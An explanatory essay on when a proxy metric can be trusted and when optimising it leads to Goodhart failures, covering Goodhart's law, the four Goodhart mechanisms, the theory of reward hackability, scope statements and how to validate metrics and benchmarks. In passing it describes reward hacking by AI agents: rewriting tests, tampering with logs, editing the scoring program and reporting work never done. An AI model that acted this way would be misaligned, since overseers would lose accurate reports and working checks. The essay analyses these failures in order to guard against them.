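# When a proxy metric is good enough to rely on, and when optimising it is dangerous

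## Proxies, objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of something people care about but cannot measure directly or cheaply enough. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use automatic scores as a proxy for the quality of a system's work. David Manheim of the University of Haifa notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that such metrics have helped improve medicine, public safety and schooling. They have also failed publicly and often, usually after somebody began using them to guide decisions. In practice, it is hard to tell in advance whether a given use of a proxy is safe.

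The same score for the quality of written text can be used to choose between drafts or to train an AI system. In the first case, a language model drafts four summaries of a long document, software scores each draft, and a person reads the one with the highest score. In the second, developers use the score as the reward for training an agent, an AI system that uses tools to search files and run code, then writes up what it did. After the agent attempts a task, the training procedure adjusts it to make whatever earned a high score more likely, and this process repeats a great many times.

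Both uses rely on the same score. With the summaries, the score is used only to select among drafts that the model would have written anyway, and a reader checks the choice. In training, the score shapes what the agent writes and does, including actions that nobody considered when building it. Judging whether either use is acceptable requires evidence beyond the score itself.

The *intended objective* is what the people in charge want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, that is a summary that gives the reader a true picture of the document, or a task that the agent has really completed. The objective has to be coherent. Manheim points out that if the members of a committee want incompatible things and haven't noticed, there may be no metric that tracks all of their goals, and no amount of checking will produce one. The *proxy* is the score. A *gold measure* is usually still a proxy,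 but a more expensive one that comes closer to the intended objective, such as having an expert read the whole document and then mark the summary line by line. People use it to check the proxy on a sample of cases because using it on all of them would be too expensive.

The score in this example would typically come from a *reward model*. Developers show people (or another AI system) pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train a model to predict the preference. The model gives any new answer a single number. A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns a situation into an output, and the *base policy* is the system's behaviour before anyone optimises it against that number. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly outcomes are selected or trained for a high score. Picking the best of four drafts applies little pressure, while a long training run can apply a lot.

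These terms separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the proxy tracks the objective now, on the outputs that the base policy produces. The second is whether it will keep tracking the objective once someone optimises it. A yes to the first is weak evidence for a yes to the second, because optimisation changes which outputs the system produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, describes the usual course of events. Early in training, high reward goes with real quality, but strong optimisation then moves the system towards kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the reward model, where superficial features dominate the score. The survey gives the example of an evaluator that awards a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. That defect is invisible and harmless while the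 system writes only valid proofs, but it starts to matter when fabrication is the easier way to get the mark.

A noisy score whose errors no output can influence may also remain more reliable under optimisation than an accurate score with one flaw that a system can find.

### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply. There are several ways of totalling the money in an economy, called monetary aggregates, and each country tended to choose the one whose past relation to national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls, in an account reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had targeted. An oil shock and a property bust were disturbing every economic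 relation at the time, but they do not obviously explain why the targeted aggregates should have fared worst.

Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He has since described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. In his later explanation, people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to show success, so they may change their own conduct or tolerate manipulation by others.

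The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view from the study of social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which was presented at a conference in 1974. He thought achievement tests could be a good guide to what pupils have learned as long as teachers teach in the ordinary way and aim at broad ability. Once the scores become "the goal of the teaching process", they stop being informative and the teaching suffers. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that were going to be on it.

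Campbell and Goodhart were worried about somewhat different things. Manheim puts it this way: Campbell looked at people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart looked at an inference that fails when the rules change. What they share is that both were writing about control. Neither claimed that observing a quantity spoils it. Campbell even had a rough comparison to the contrary. In Chicago, elaborate precautions surrounded the counting of votes and hardly any surrounded the census, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought them right. Votes had long decided jobs, money and power, whereas until recently political decisions had made little use of the census figures. (He conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal.)

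The version that most people know is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This overstates what Goodhart and Campbell wrote. Goodhart described a tendency. Campbell wrote that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it. He also thought that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune, even though it was already a regular part of political decisions. Strathern's wording doesn't allow for degrees or exceptions, and some glosses are even less faithful. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, takes the law to be that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, which leaves out the element of control.

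Goodhart has since helped to build a model in which a targeted measure keeps its accuracy. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a linear prediction formula to unmanipulated data and then publishes it. People who want a high prediction can now inflate the inputs, at a cost. Suppose that shifting an input by *a* costs a person (*c*/2)*a*², and that the formula gives that input the weight β. Each unit of inflation adds β to the prediction, so the person inflates until the marginal cost *ca* equals β, which gives *a* = β/*c*. The prediction is then too high by β*a*, or β²/*c*. For example, if β is 2 and *c* is 4, everyone shifts the input by 0.5 and gains one point.

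A statistician who ignores manipulation would be wrong about everybody by the same amount. A statistician who knows how difficult it is to manipulate the inputs can subtract that error from the formula in advance. If the difficulty depends on the percentage by which people inflate an input, the statistician needs to shrink the weights instead. The predictions are then as good as they were on unmanipulated data, though people still waste resources on manipulation that gains them nothing.

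The repair depends on knowing every input that people can manipulate and how hard each one is to manipulate. Developers may know this for some credit applications, but they don't when an agent finds a route to a high score that they hadn't thought of. So the useful question about a proxy that is being optimised is in what specific ways it might stop tracking the objective.

### Four ways for the link to break

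In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. In their simplest model, a decision-maker cannot see the goal *G*, so keeps only the options on which a metric *M* reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way to optimise harder. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

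Measurement error alone is enough to cause regressional failure. If *M* equals *G* plus random noise, an option with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but noise probably also raised its score, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. Height correlates with skill at basketball, for example, but among very tall people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. This affects every imperfect metric, and the shortfall grows by a calculable amount as selection gets stronger. One can check for it by measuring the selected options again with a gold measure whose errors are independent of the proxy's.

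The regressional effect is also the mildest of the four mechanisms. In the model with normally distributed noise, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and the harm is in expecting too much of it. For this reason, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that the original law was about regressional effects, and finds any definition that includes them very broad. The objection has some force, though the effect probably played a small part in Goodhart's own episode. Central banks picked the aggregates with the most stable record, and part of that stability may have been luck. Without that luck, the chosen aggregates would have become closer in stability to the rest, but not the least stable of all, which is what Goodhart thought he saw.

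Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a proxy into extreme cases where its relation to the goal, learned from ordinary cases, no longer holds. Sometimes the learned relation was a simplification that worked only in the middle of the range, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. Sometimes the world or the instrument works differently at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer match the damage. More data from ordinary cases will not expose the failure, so evaluators need to apply the gold measure to the highest-scoring outputs and to outputs unlike those the base policy produces.

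Regressional and extremal failures can both arise when someone only selects among existing options, but causal failure requires someone to act on the system. For example, a teacher sees that pupils who do well on one test also do well on another, and trains them in test-taking. This changes one of the traits behind both results, so the scores may then predict each other less well. More crudely, a teacher could alter the marks, which raises the metric without changing what pupils have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even to someone who understood the original relation perfectly, because the action changes it. Even a strong correlation will not reveal the problem, so checking for it requires an experiment that raises the proxy by the planned means and tests whether the gold measure rises too.

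Using the quality score to choose one of four finished summaries does not alter any of them, so it cannot cause a causal failure, although it can still favour a lucky or strange draft. Using the score for training does alter the agent, and an agent with tools may be able to alter whatever produces its score. That would be a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its reward while doing badly on the intended objective. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and tampering with logs among the known patterns.

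In adversarial failure, someone other than the decision-maker optimises the metric. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A review of typical cases before the bounty would have found nothing wrong, because nobody was breeding cobras yet. The way to check for this kind of failure is to try to game the metric before relying on it, which Manheim calls pre-gaming.

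The four categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary works through the other mechanisms and that the four often occur together. An agent that rewrites its own tests, for example, fits both the causal and the adversarial description. The taxonomy's critic finds "adversarial" too broad a category, and notes that its definition refers to agents while the regressional and extremal definitions are statistical. It isn't necessary to know whether the agent has goals of its own, because a training procedure that rewards whatever scores well will reinforce an exploit that the agent found by chance. For choosing a check, the category matters less than the fact that a search for high scores can make a rare flaw common, and that random sampling of ordinary outputs is a bad way to find rare flaws.

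A proxy can pass one of these checks and fail another. A score may agree closely with expert readers on everyday summaries, but that agreement doesn't show whether the score stays reliable at the top of its range, when someone intervenes to raise it, or when a system is searching for loopholes. Deciding whether to rely on a proxy therefore involves stating the use, checking that the proxy tracks the objective on the cases in scope, checking that raising the proxy raises the objective, and measuring how much optimisation it can withstand. The remaining steps are to look for severe failures hidden by good average results, deliberately try to make the proxy fail, limit the optimisation and monitor for signs that the proxy has stopped tracking the objective, and weigh the evidence against the harm from being wrong.

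## Stating what the proxy will be used for

Whether a metric is good enough depends on which options are available and what happens to the option that scores highest. Some metrics can be rejected without knowing how they will be used, because they are bad for every purpose. An example is a score for summaries that has nothing to do with their quality.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalise this point in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such switch exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when one has a higher true reward.

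Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. A useful simplification would lie between these two, and whether one exists depends on the set of policies.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. Each morning the robot picks one of three plans. Later, a software update adds a fourth.

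| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |
| Clean only the attic (added by the update) | 1 | 1 |

With the first three plans, this crude proxy is unhackable. It gives its highest score to cleaning the whole house, which is what the owner wants most. The update changes the available plans but not the proxy or the owner's wishes. Cleaning only the attic now scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although it is worth less to the owner. It also ties for the top score, so a robot that breaks ties by saving battery would clean only the attic, and the owner would get 1 instead of 3.

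A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom does better. It is unhackable over all eight combinations of rooms, because the room it leaves out is worth no more than either of the rooms it counts. But a modest change in one room's value can make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score 2 against the kitchen's 1 but are worth only 2.5 against 3.

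The proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can toss a coin to decide what to clean. A plan to clean the attic on heads and nothing on tails has an average proxy score of 0.5 and an average true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. The coin-toss plan therefore has the higher proxy score but the lower true value.

This is an instance of a general result. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the non-trivial true reward does. A proxy can be simpler than the true reward only by treating some unequal policies as equal, and a little randomness is then enough to give the worse policy a slightly higher proxy score than the better one. The result still holds if we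 consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain a continuous region of policies, which is all the proof requires.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually alters the true reward until two policies swap places in the ranking. The policies must tie just before they swap, and the altered reward at that point is the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it is expected to take each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies always fails this condition, because any two points lie on a line. If the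 two policies have unequal value, a proxy can only agree with the true order, reverse it, or tie them and become trivial.

The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but finding it this way requires already knowing the true reward. The guarantee also doesn't extend to proxies that consist of the correct reward computed in an imperfect simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, even with a finite set of policies, the same conditions don't guarantee a useful simulation that never reverses the order of two policies.

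The impossibility result may be less worrying than it sounds, because Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. They give the example of a robot that could in principle solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The dishwashing score wouldn't reward this, so it counts as hackable, but that is no reason to worry about using it. A proxy can also be hackable without any system ever hacking it.

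*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Suppose the robot used to clean the bedroom and kitchen on most days and the whole house on the others. Switching to the attic alone would be reward hacking, because the owner used to get at least 2 a day and now gets 1. If the robot used to do nothing on nine days out of ten and clean the whole house on the tenth, the owner used to get 0.3 a day on average, and the same switch would be an improvement. So even under this definition, whether optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking depends partly on what the robot did before.

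Choosing among four drafts is a choice from a finite set, although nobody knows in advance which drafts the model will write. Training moves a model through a continuous range of stochastic policies, where the impossibility result applies, at least in the theorem's idealised setting. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but they still suggest using them to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

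### Precedents in medicine and educational testing

Drug regulators have a similar problem with biomarkers, which are measurable characteristics of the body, such as blood pressure, that indicate a biological process or a response to treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *qualifies* a biomarker for a stated *context of use*, not for use in general. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health's Biomarker Working Group, defines the context of use as a full and clear description of how people will use the tool and for what purpose. It calls a biomarker "fit-for-purpose" when it has been validated enough for the proposed use.

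The contexts can be very narrow. The FDA's *Context of Use* gives the example of a safety biomarker for detecting acute drug-induced changes to the kidney tubules in male rats. In another example, from the FDA's *Context of Use Transcript*, researchers may use total kidney volume, together with age and a measure of kidney function, to select patients with an inherited form of polycystic kidney disease for clinical trials. That qualification does not allow a company to cite a reduction in kidney volume as evidence that its drug works. Doing so would treat kidney volume as a surrogate endpoint, which requires evidence that a drug's effect on the volume predicts a benefit to patients.

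There is often too little data to support a broad context of use for a biomarker. The FDA may then qualify the biomarker for a limited context, and people can gather evidence for a broader one as they use it. Developers could introduce an AI proxy in the same gradual way, but using its score to choose between ordinary drafts for a year would reveal little about the drafts a model would write after training on that score.

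*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the FDA, extends the idea to AI. The FDA asks companies to rate the risk of relying on a model by combining the model's influence, relative to other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one hypothetical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The risk is high because influence and consequence are both high. In another, a model checks images of vials to see whether they hold the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the FDA rates the risk as medium because the manufacturer independently measures a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence.

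In the vial example, the sample protects much better against a model that is often wrong than against one that misses a rare fault. If the fault affects one vial in 10,000, a sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including a faulty one. Neither example involves anyone changing the patients or the vials to get a better output from the model. If developers will optimise a proxy, the statement about its use also needs to cover changes made to improve the score.

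Educational testing has its own version of context of use. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two of the field's main theorists of validity, held that a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and a use of them. A reading test might be good evidence for placing a child in a reading group and poor evidence for dismissing the child's teacher. On Kane's approach, whoever proposes a use sets out the chain of inferences that leads from a pupil's answers to the decision, then looks for evidence for each link. (Construct validity, the question of whether a test measures the property it is said to measure, concerns part of this chain.)

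*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) similarly limits the use of its 18 test items, which test whether language models can tell real instructions from quoted or embedded ones. The items are meant only for diagnosing problems in the items themselves, the marking and the behaviour of particular models. Certifying a system for deployment and ranking vendors would each need new evidence. Reynolds's pilot shows why this restriction is sensible. A language model marked 54 outputs, and its exact agreement with his labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1% depending on the type of label, but it agreed with him on none of the outputs he had marked as risky. Most outputs carried no risk, so a judge could agree often while missing the few risky ones. With 54 outputs and one person's provisional labels, the pilot is weak evidence about AI judges in general, but it shows that a high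 agreement rate doesn't make this judge fit for finding risky outputs.

### What to write down

A *scope statement* sets out the conditions under which people intend to rely on a proxy. It covers which decision the proxy informs and how, the range of cases and systems it will be used on, and how much search it will guide. It also covers the worst error that could result, whether anyone could undo it, and who gains from a high score.

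The decision the proxy will inform should be specific enough that someone could get it wrong. "Assessing the quality of summaries" is too vague, but "choosing which of four drafts an analyst will read" describes a specific action, so we can ask what happens if the choice is bad.

How a proxy informs a decision matters because some uses put much more optimisation pressure on it than others. Someone may read a score alongside other evidence. A team may use it to rank several systems, or to select one output and discard the rest. Developers may also train on it. One use tends to lead to another. If a laboratory publishes a ranking that it meant people only to read, developers elsewhere may start using it to choose between versions of their models.

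It is easy to leave the range of cases and systems unstated, because everyone involved thinks they know it. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) devised a form with eight fields for describing what an evaluation covers, including who will use the system, what ability is being evaluated and what varies from case to case. They tried it with social workers in American schools who used chatbots to suggest questions for discussion with teachers. Six of the social workers found missing factors and ambiguous categories in a draft of the form, and revised it until they agreed on all of it. The draft drew on earlier research with the same organisation, so even people who know the work well may not have its full scope in mind. The statement should also name the systems, because a score that works on one model's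 drafts may not work on those of a newer model that writes differently.

The amount of search includes everything anyone has tried and compared using the score. If a team generates four drafts for each document and keeps the best one, but also tested 50 versions of the prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, it has searched much more than "best of four" suggests. If the proxy will be used for training, the statement should give the number of attempts and updates, and any limit on how far the trained policy may move from the base policy.

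The statement should include the worst error that could plausibly happen within the scope, even if it is rare. It also matters whether anyone would notice the error in time and could reverse it. A bad summary may waste an afternoon, but an agent with access to a company's files could delete the only copy of a document.

Finally, somebody usually benefits from a high score, such as a vendor, a manager with a target, or a contractor like the ones in Texarkana who taught the answers to the test. A training procedure can also push the score up, even if the system has no goals. Recording this helps evaluators decide whether they can treat errors in the score as accidents or should expect someone to look for them or a process to find them.

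### When the stakes are low

A scope statement can be kept short by saying that the stakes are low, if the phrase is used precisely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a low-stakes situation as one where no handful of decisions can do much harm and what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system encounters an unfamiliar kind of case, it may do badly for a while, but further training on those cases corrects it before the losses become serious.

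In the formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions it takes for retraining to catch up. Over *T* decisions, the goal is for the system to fall short of one that shares our aims by no more than a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the allowed average shortfall per decision shrinks as *T* grows.

For example, suppose the constant is 1 and a system makes a million decisions, each of which can lose at most one unit. If retraining catches up after 100 decisions, the permitted shortfall is 100 × 1,000, or 100,000 units, which is a tenth of the maximum possible loss. If it takes 1,000 decisions, the bound guarantees nothing, because the permitted shortfall is a million units, the same as the maximum possible loss.

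This means a proxy doesn't have to be right in advance about situations that haven't come up yet. But Christiano's argument that training can reach this goal assumes a perfect objective, and he uses the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good one. Low stakes give a system time to learn from its errors, but that doesn't help if the proxy keeps rewarding them. Even with a perfect objective, the mathematical guarantee covers only a simpler class of learning problems. For neural networks, he gives reasons to expect something similar but no proof.

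Small errors can add up this way. Suppose the quality score doesn't penalise a summary for leaving out a caveat, and each missing caveat does a tenth of a unit of harm. After a million such summaries, the total harm is 100,000 units. It keeps growing with each summary, and retraining on the same score won't reduce it. Christiano acknowledges a larger version of this problem. Even in a world with so many safeguards that nothing big can change quickly, AI could make things worse through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

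Some harms don't show up in individual decisions. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) points out that psychological harm from over-reliance on chatbots comes from a pattern of interaction over time rather than any single output. In its example of a classroom chatbot, the worry is that teachers and students will gradually defer to it instead of using their own judgement. This could happen even if every answer were acceptable. A claim of low stakes therefore needs a limit on the total harm and a gold measure of the accumulated result, such as how well students work without the chatbot.

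A system can also leave the low-stakes setting without anybody noticing. An office might at first read automatic summaries only for background, then later feed them into a program that approves payments, which raises ρ. Reviewers who have seen no problems for months might start checking only once a quarter, which raises *k*. The score would look the same after either change. Giving a system tools can also take it out of the low-stakes setting, because Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources. An agent that can edit the program that scores it fails this condition, even if its official task is minor.

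A practical step is to list the changes that would take the proxy beyond its stated use: new permissions, new uses of the output, or a longer gap between checks. After any of these, people would be relying on the proxy for a new purpose and would need to look at the evidence again.

### Two scope statements

For the document summaries, a scope statement might read as follows (the details are invented):

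> The office uses the quality score to choose one of four draft summaries, which an analyst then reads. The drafts come from one named model with a fixed prompt and summarise English-language policy reports of up to 100 pages. Nobody uses the score to train the model or adjust the prompt. The worst plausible error is a misleading summary that the analyst believes. Analysts must check the original report before they cite it, so the office can normally correct such an error within days. Nobody's pay or contract depends on the score. This scope no longer applies if the office changes the model, generates more than four drafts, or uses summaries that no analyst has read.

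For the agent trained on the same score, it might read:

The developer uses the quality score as the reward for training an agent that searches files, runs code and reports what it did. The agent repairs software on copied files, in an environment with no connection to the internet or the scoring program. Training lasts at most 20,000 updates, with 16 attempts at a task before each update, for a maximum of 320,000 attempts. The worst plausible error during training is that the agent learns to report work it has not done. The developer keeps the earlier version and can return to it if somebody detects the problem. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and the team also benefits from a rising score because its deadline depends on it. The stated use does not include release to customers, whose files the agent could damage irreversibly. The statement no longer applies if the agent gains access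 to live files, the internet or the scoring program.

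## Checking that the proxy tracks the objective on cases in scope

The office in the first scope statement wants to use its quality score to choose one of four draft summaries. It first needs evidence, from the reports it handles and the model it uses, that higher-scoring drafts are better, because evidence from other settings may not transfer. ROUGE, a long-established metric, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text metrics, describes a study in which ROUGE agreed poorly with people's ratings of meeting summaries. It also reports that studies of other metrics have often found no correlation with human judgement, or inconsistent results.

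### How to run the check

The office should first write down the *construct*, the property it wants the score to measure. "Quality" is too vague, because two careful readers could mark the same summary differently without either being wrong. A better definition might be that an analyst who reads only the summary will believe nothing false about the report and will know its main conclusions. Experts should mark accuracy and completeness separately, since the score might track only one of them.

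The cases should come from the intended use. The office could pick 100 reports at random from the past year and generate four drafts of each, using the model and prompt in the scope statement. A convenient sample can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's results on those questions wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

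Experts then apply the gold measure by reading each report and marking its drafts without seeing the drafts' scores. At least two experts should mark some of the same drafts, because the gold measure has errors too.

As Reynolds's pilot showed, percentage agreement can look good even when a judge misses the few cases that matter. Suppose 5 of 100 summaries are misleading and an automatic check passes all 100. It agrees with the experts on 95% of the summaries but finds none of the misleading ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by using (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Here *p* and *e* are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

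The right statistic depends on who rates what, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, sets out the main cases:

| Raters | Kind of rating | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The same two for every item | Unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more, or a changing panel, with the same number of ratings for each item | Unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more | Ordered marks, such as 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha |
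| Any number, with some ratings missing | Any | Krippendorff's alpha |
| The same two for every item | Continuous scores | Intraclass correlation |

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. The papers were chosen to cover known kinds of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, rising from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Raters could meet any of these minimums and still all be wrong, for instance if none of them opened the original report.

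With both sets of marks, the office can measure how well the score ranks the drafts. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the proxy and the gold measure put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 to −1. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), a study of metrics for generated text, relays the objections that the more familiar Pearson correlation is hard to interpret and that a few extremely good or bad systems can inflate it. The study adds that even a perfect metric would not agree perfectly with human marks, because the marks are noisy. Since the office will only choose between drafts of the same report, it should compare drafts within each set of four. Pooling all 400 could give a high figure just because some reports are easier to summarise than others.

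Choosing the best draft requires only a good ranking. If the office later wanted to release every summary above some score without anyone reading it first, it would also need *calibration*, meaning that a given score corresponds to a known rate of good summaries. A score can rank drafts perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as when summaries that score 90 out of 100 are accurate only half the time.

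A score can do well on average but badly on one group of cases, such as reports that are mostly tables. The office should decide in advance which groups matter and report the result for the worst one. Every figure needs an uncertainty interval. If the score picks the better draft in 27 of 30 pairs, each from a different report, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. Drafts of the same report tend to share its difficulties, so four drafts of one report provide less evidence than four drafts of different reports, and the intervals should allow for that.

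### When agreement disappears at the top

The last step is to repeat the analysis among the highest-scoring outputs, since these are the ones that people will use. Suppose that experts and an automatic score both rate ten summarising systems out of 100, and that the score is never more than 4 points away from the experts' mark. Six weak systems get 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 from the experts. Errors of up to 4 points can't reverse the order of any two of these, or lift one of them above the four strong systems:

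| System | Experts' mark | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 85 |
| B | 86 | 84 |
| C | 84 | 83 |
| D | 82 | 86 |

Ten systems make 45 pairs, and the score puts 42 of them in the right order, so Kendall's tau is high, at (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. Among the four strong systems, however, the score gets three of the six pairs wrong, so tau is 0. It ranks D, the worst of the four, first. This effect, called *range restriction*, occurs because the score's errors are about the same size for all ten systems, but the true differences are much smaller among the strong ones.

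Real evaluations show the same thing. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) looks at a comparison of retrieval systems in which a language model judged the search results in place of people. Tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.89 across all the systems but 0.51 among the top 20, so about a quarter of the pairs in that group were in the wrong order. The system ranked first using the language model's judgements came fifth in the human ranking, and the system ranked first by humans came sixth in the automatic one.

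*How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) cites similar results for machine translation and text simplification. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) compared only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differ by the small amounts common in practice. For those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was close to zero.

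Agreement doesn't always drop at the top. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found that on two datasets the metrics matched human judgments less and less well as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and some correlations turned negative. On another dataset, several versions of ROUGE matched human judgments better among the top systems than across the whole range. So the office has to measure agreement at the top, and it may need extra expert marks there to get a usefully narrow interval.

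The office will pick drafts by score, so its top band should consist of the drafts with the highest scores, including any bad ones that score too high. The retrieval and summarisation studies instead identified the best systems by human judgement. Four drafts from one model and one prompt are probably close in quality, which would restrict the range even before the office selects a top band.

### What a benchmark is evidence of

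Similar checks apply to a *benchmark*, a set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. Those tests come from the project's own fix. Developers have often quoted the percentage of tasks a model passes as a measure of its skill in software engineering. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether it does measure that skill, which is a question of construct validity.

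A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover the whole skill. Repairing 12 Python projects leaves out other programming languages, designing new software and reviewing other people's code. A test has *criterion validity* if its scores agree with an independent measure of what people care about. Here that could be whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, would accept the patches.

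*Convergent validity* requires models that do well on SWE-bench Verified to do well on other programming tests too. *Discriminant validity* requires the scores to correlate less closely with tests of something else, such as history trivia, than with those programming tests. If they correlated just as closely with trivia, the benchmark might be measuring only general capability.

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers gather evidence of this kind. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts narrowed them to 445 and recorded how each paper defined, sampled, scored and justified what it measured.

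Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a lead was due to chance. About half (53%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. The review's eight recommendations include keeping some questions secret and testing separately for confounding skills, such as producing the required output format.

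Nearly every paper had at least one weakness, but the review mainly measures what papers report, and a benchmark could track its objective well even if its paper never discusses validity. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and on the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. Because the review covers conference papers, it may also miss benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

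Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what it is claimed to measure. The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, even though *contamination* (models encountering the questions during training) has probably raised the scores. They are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

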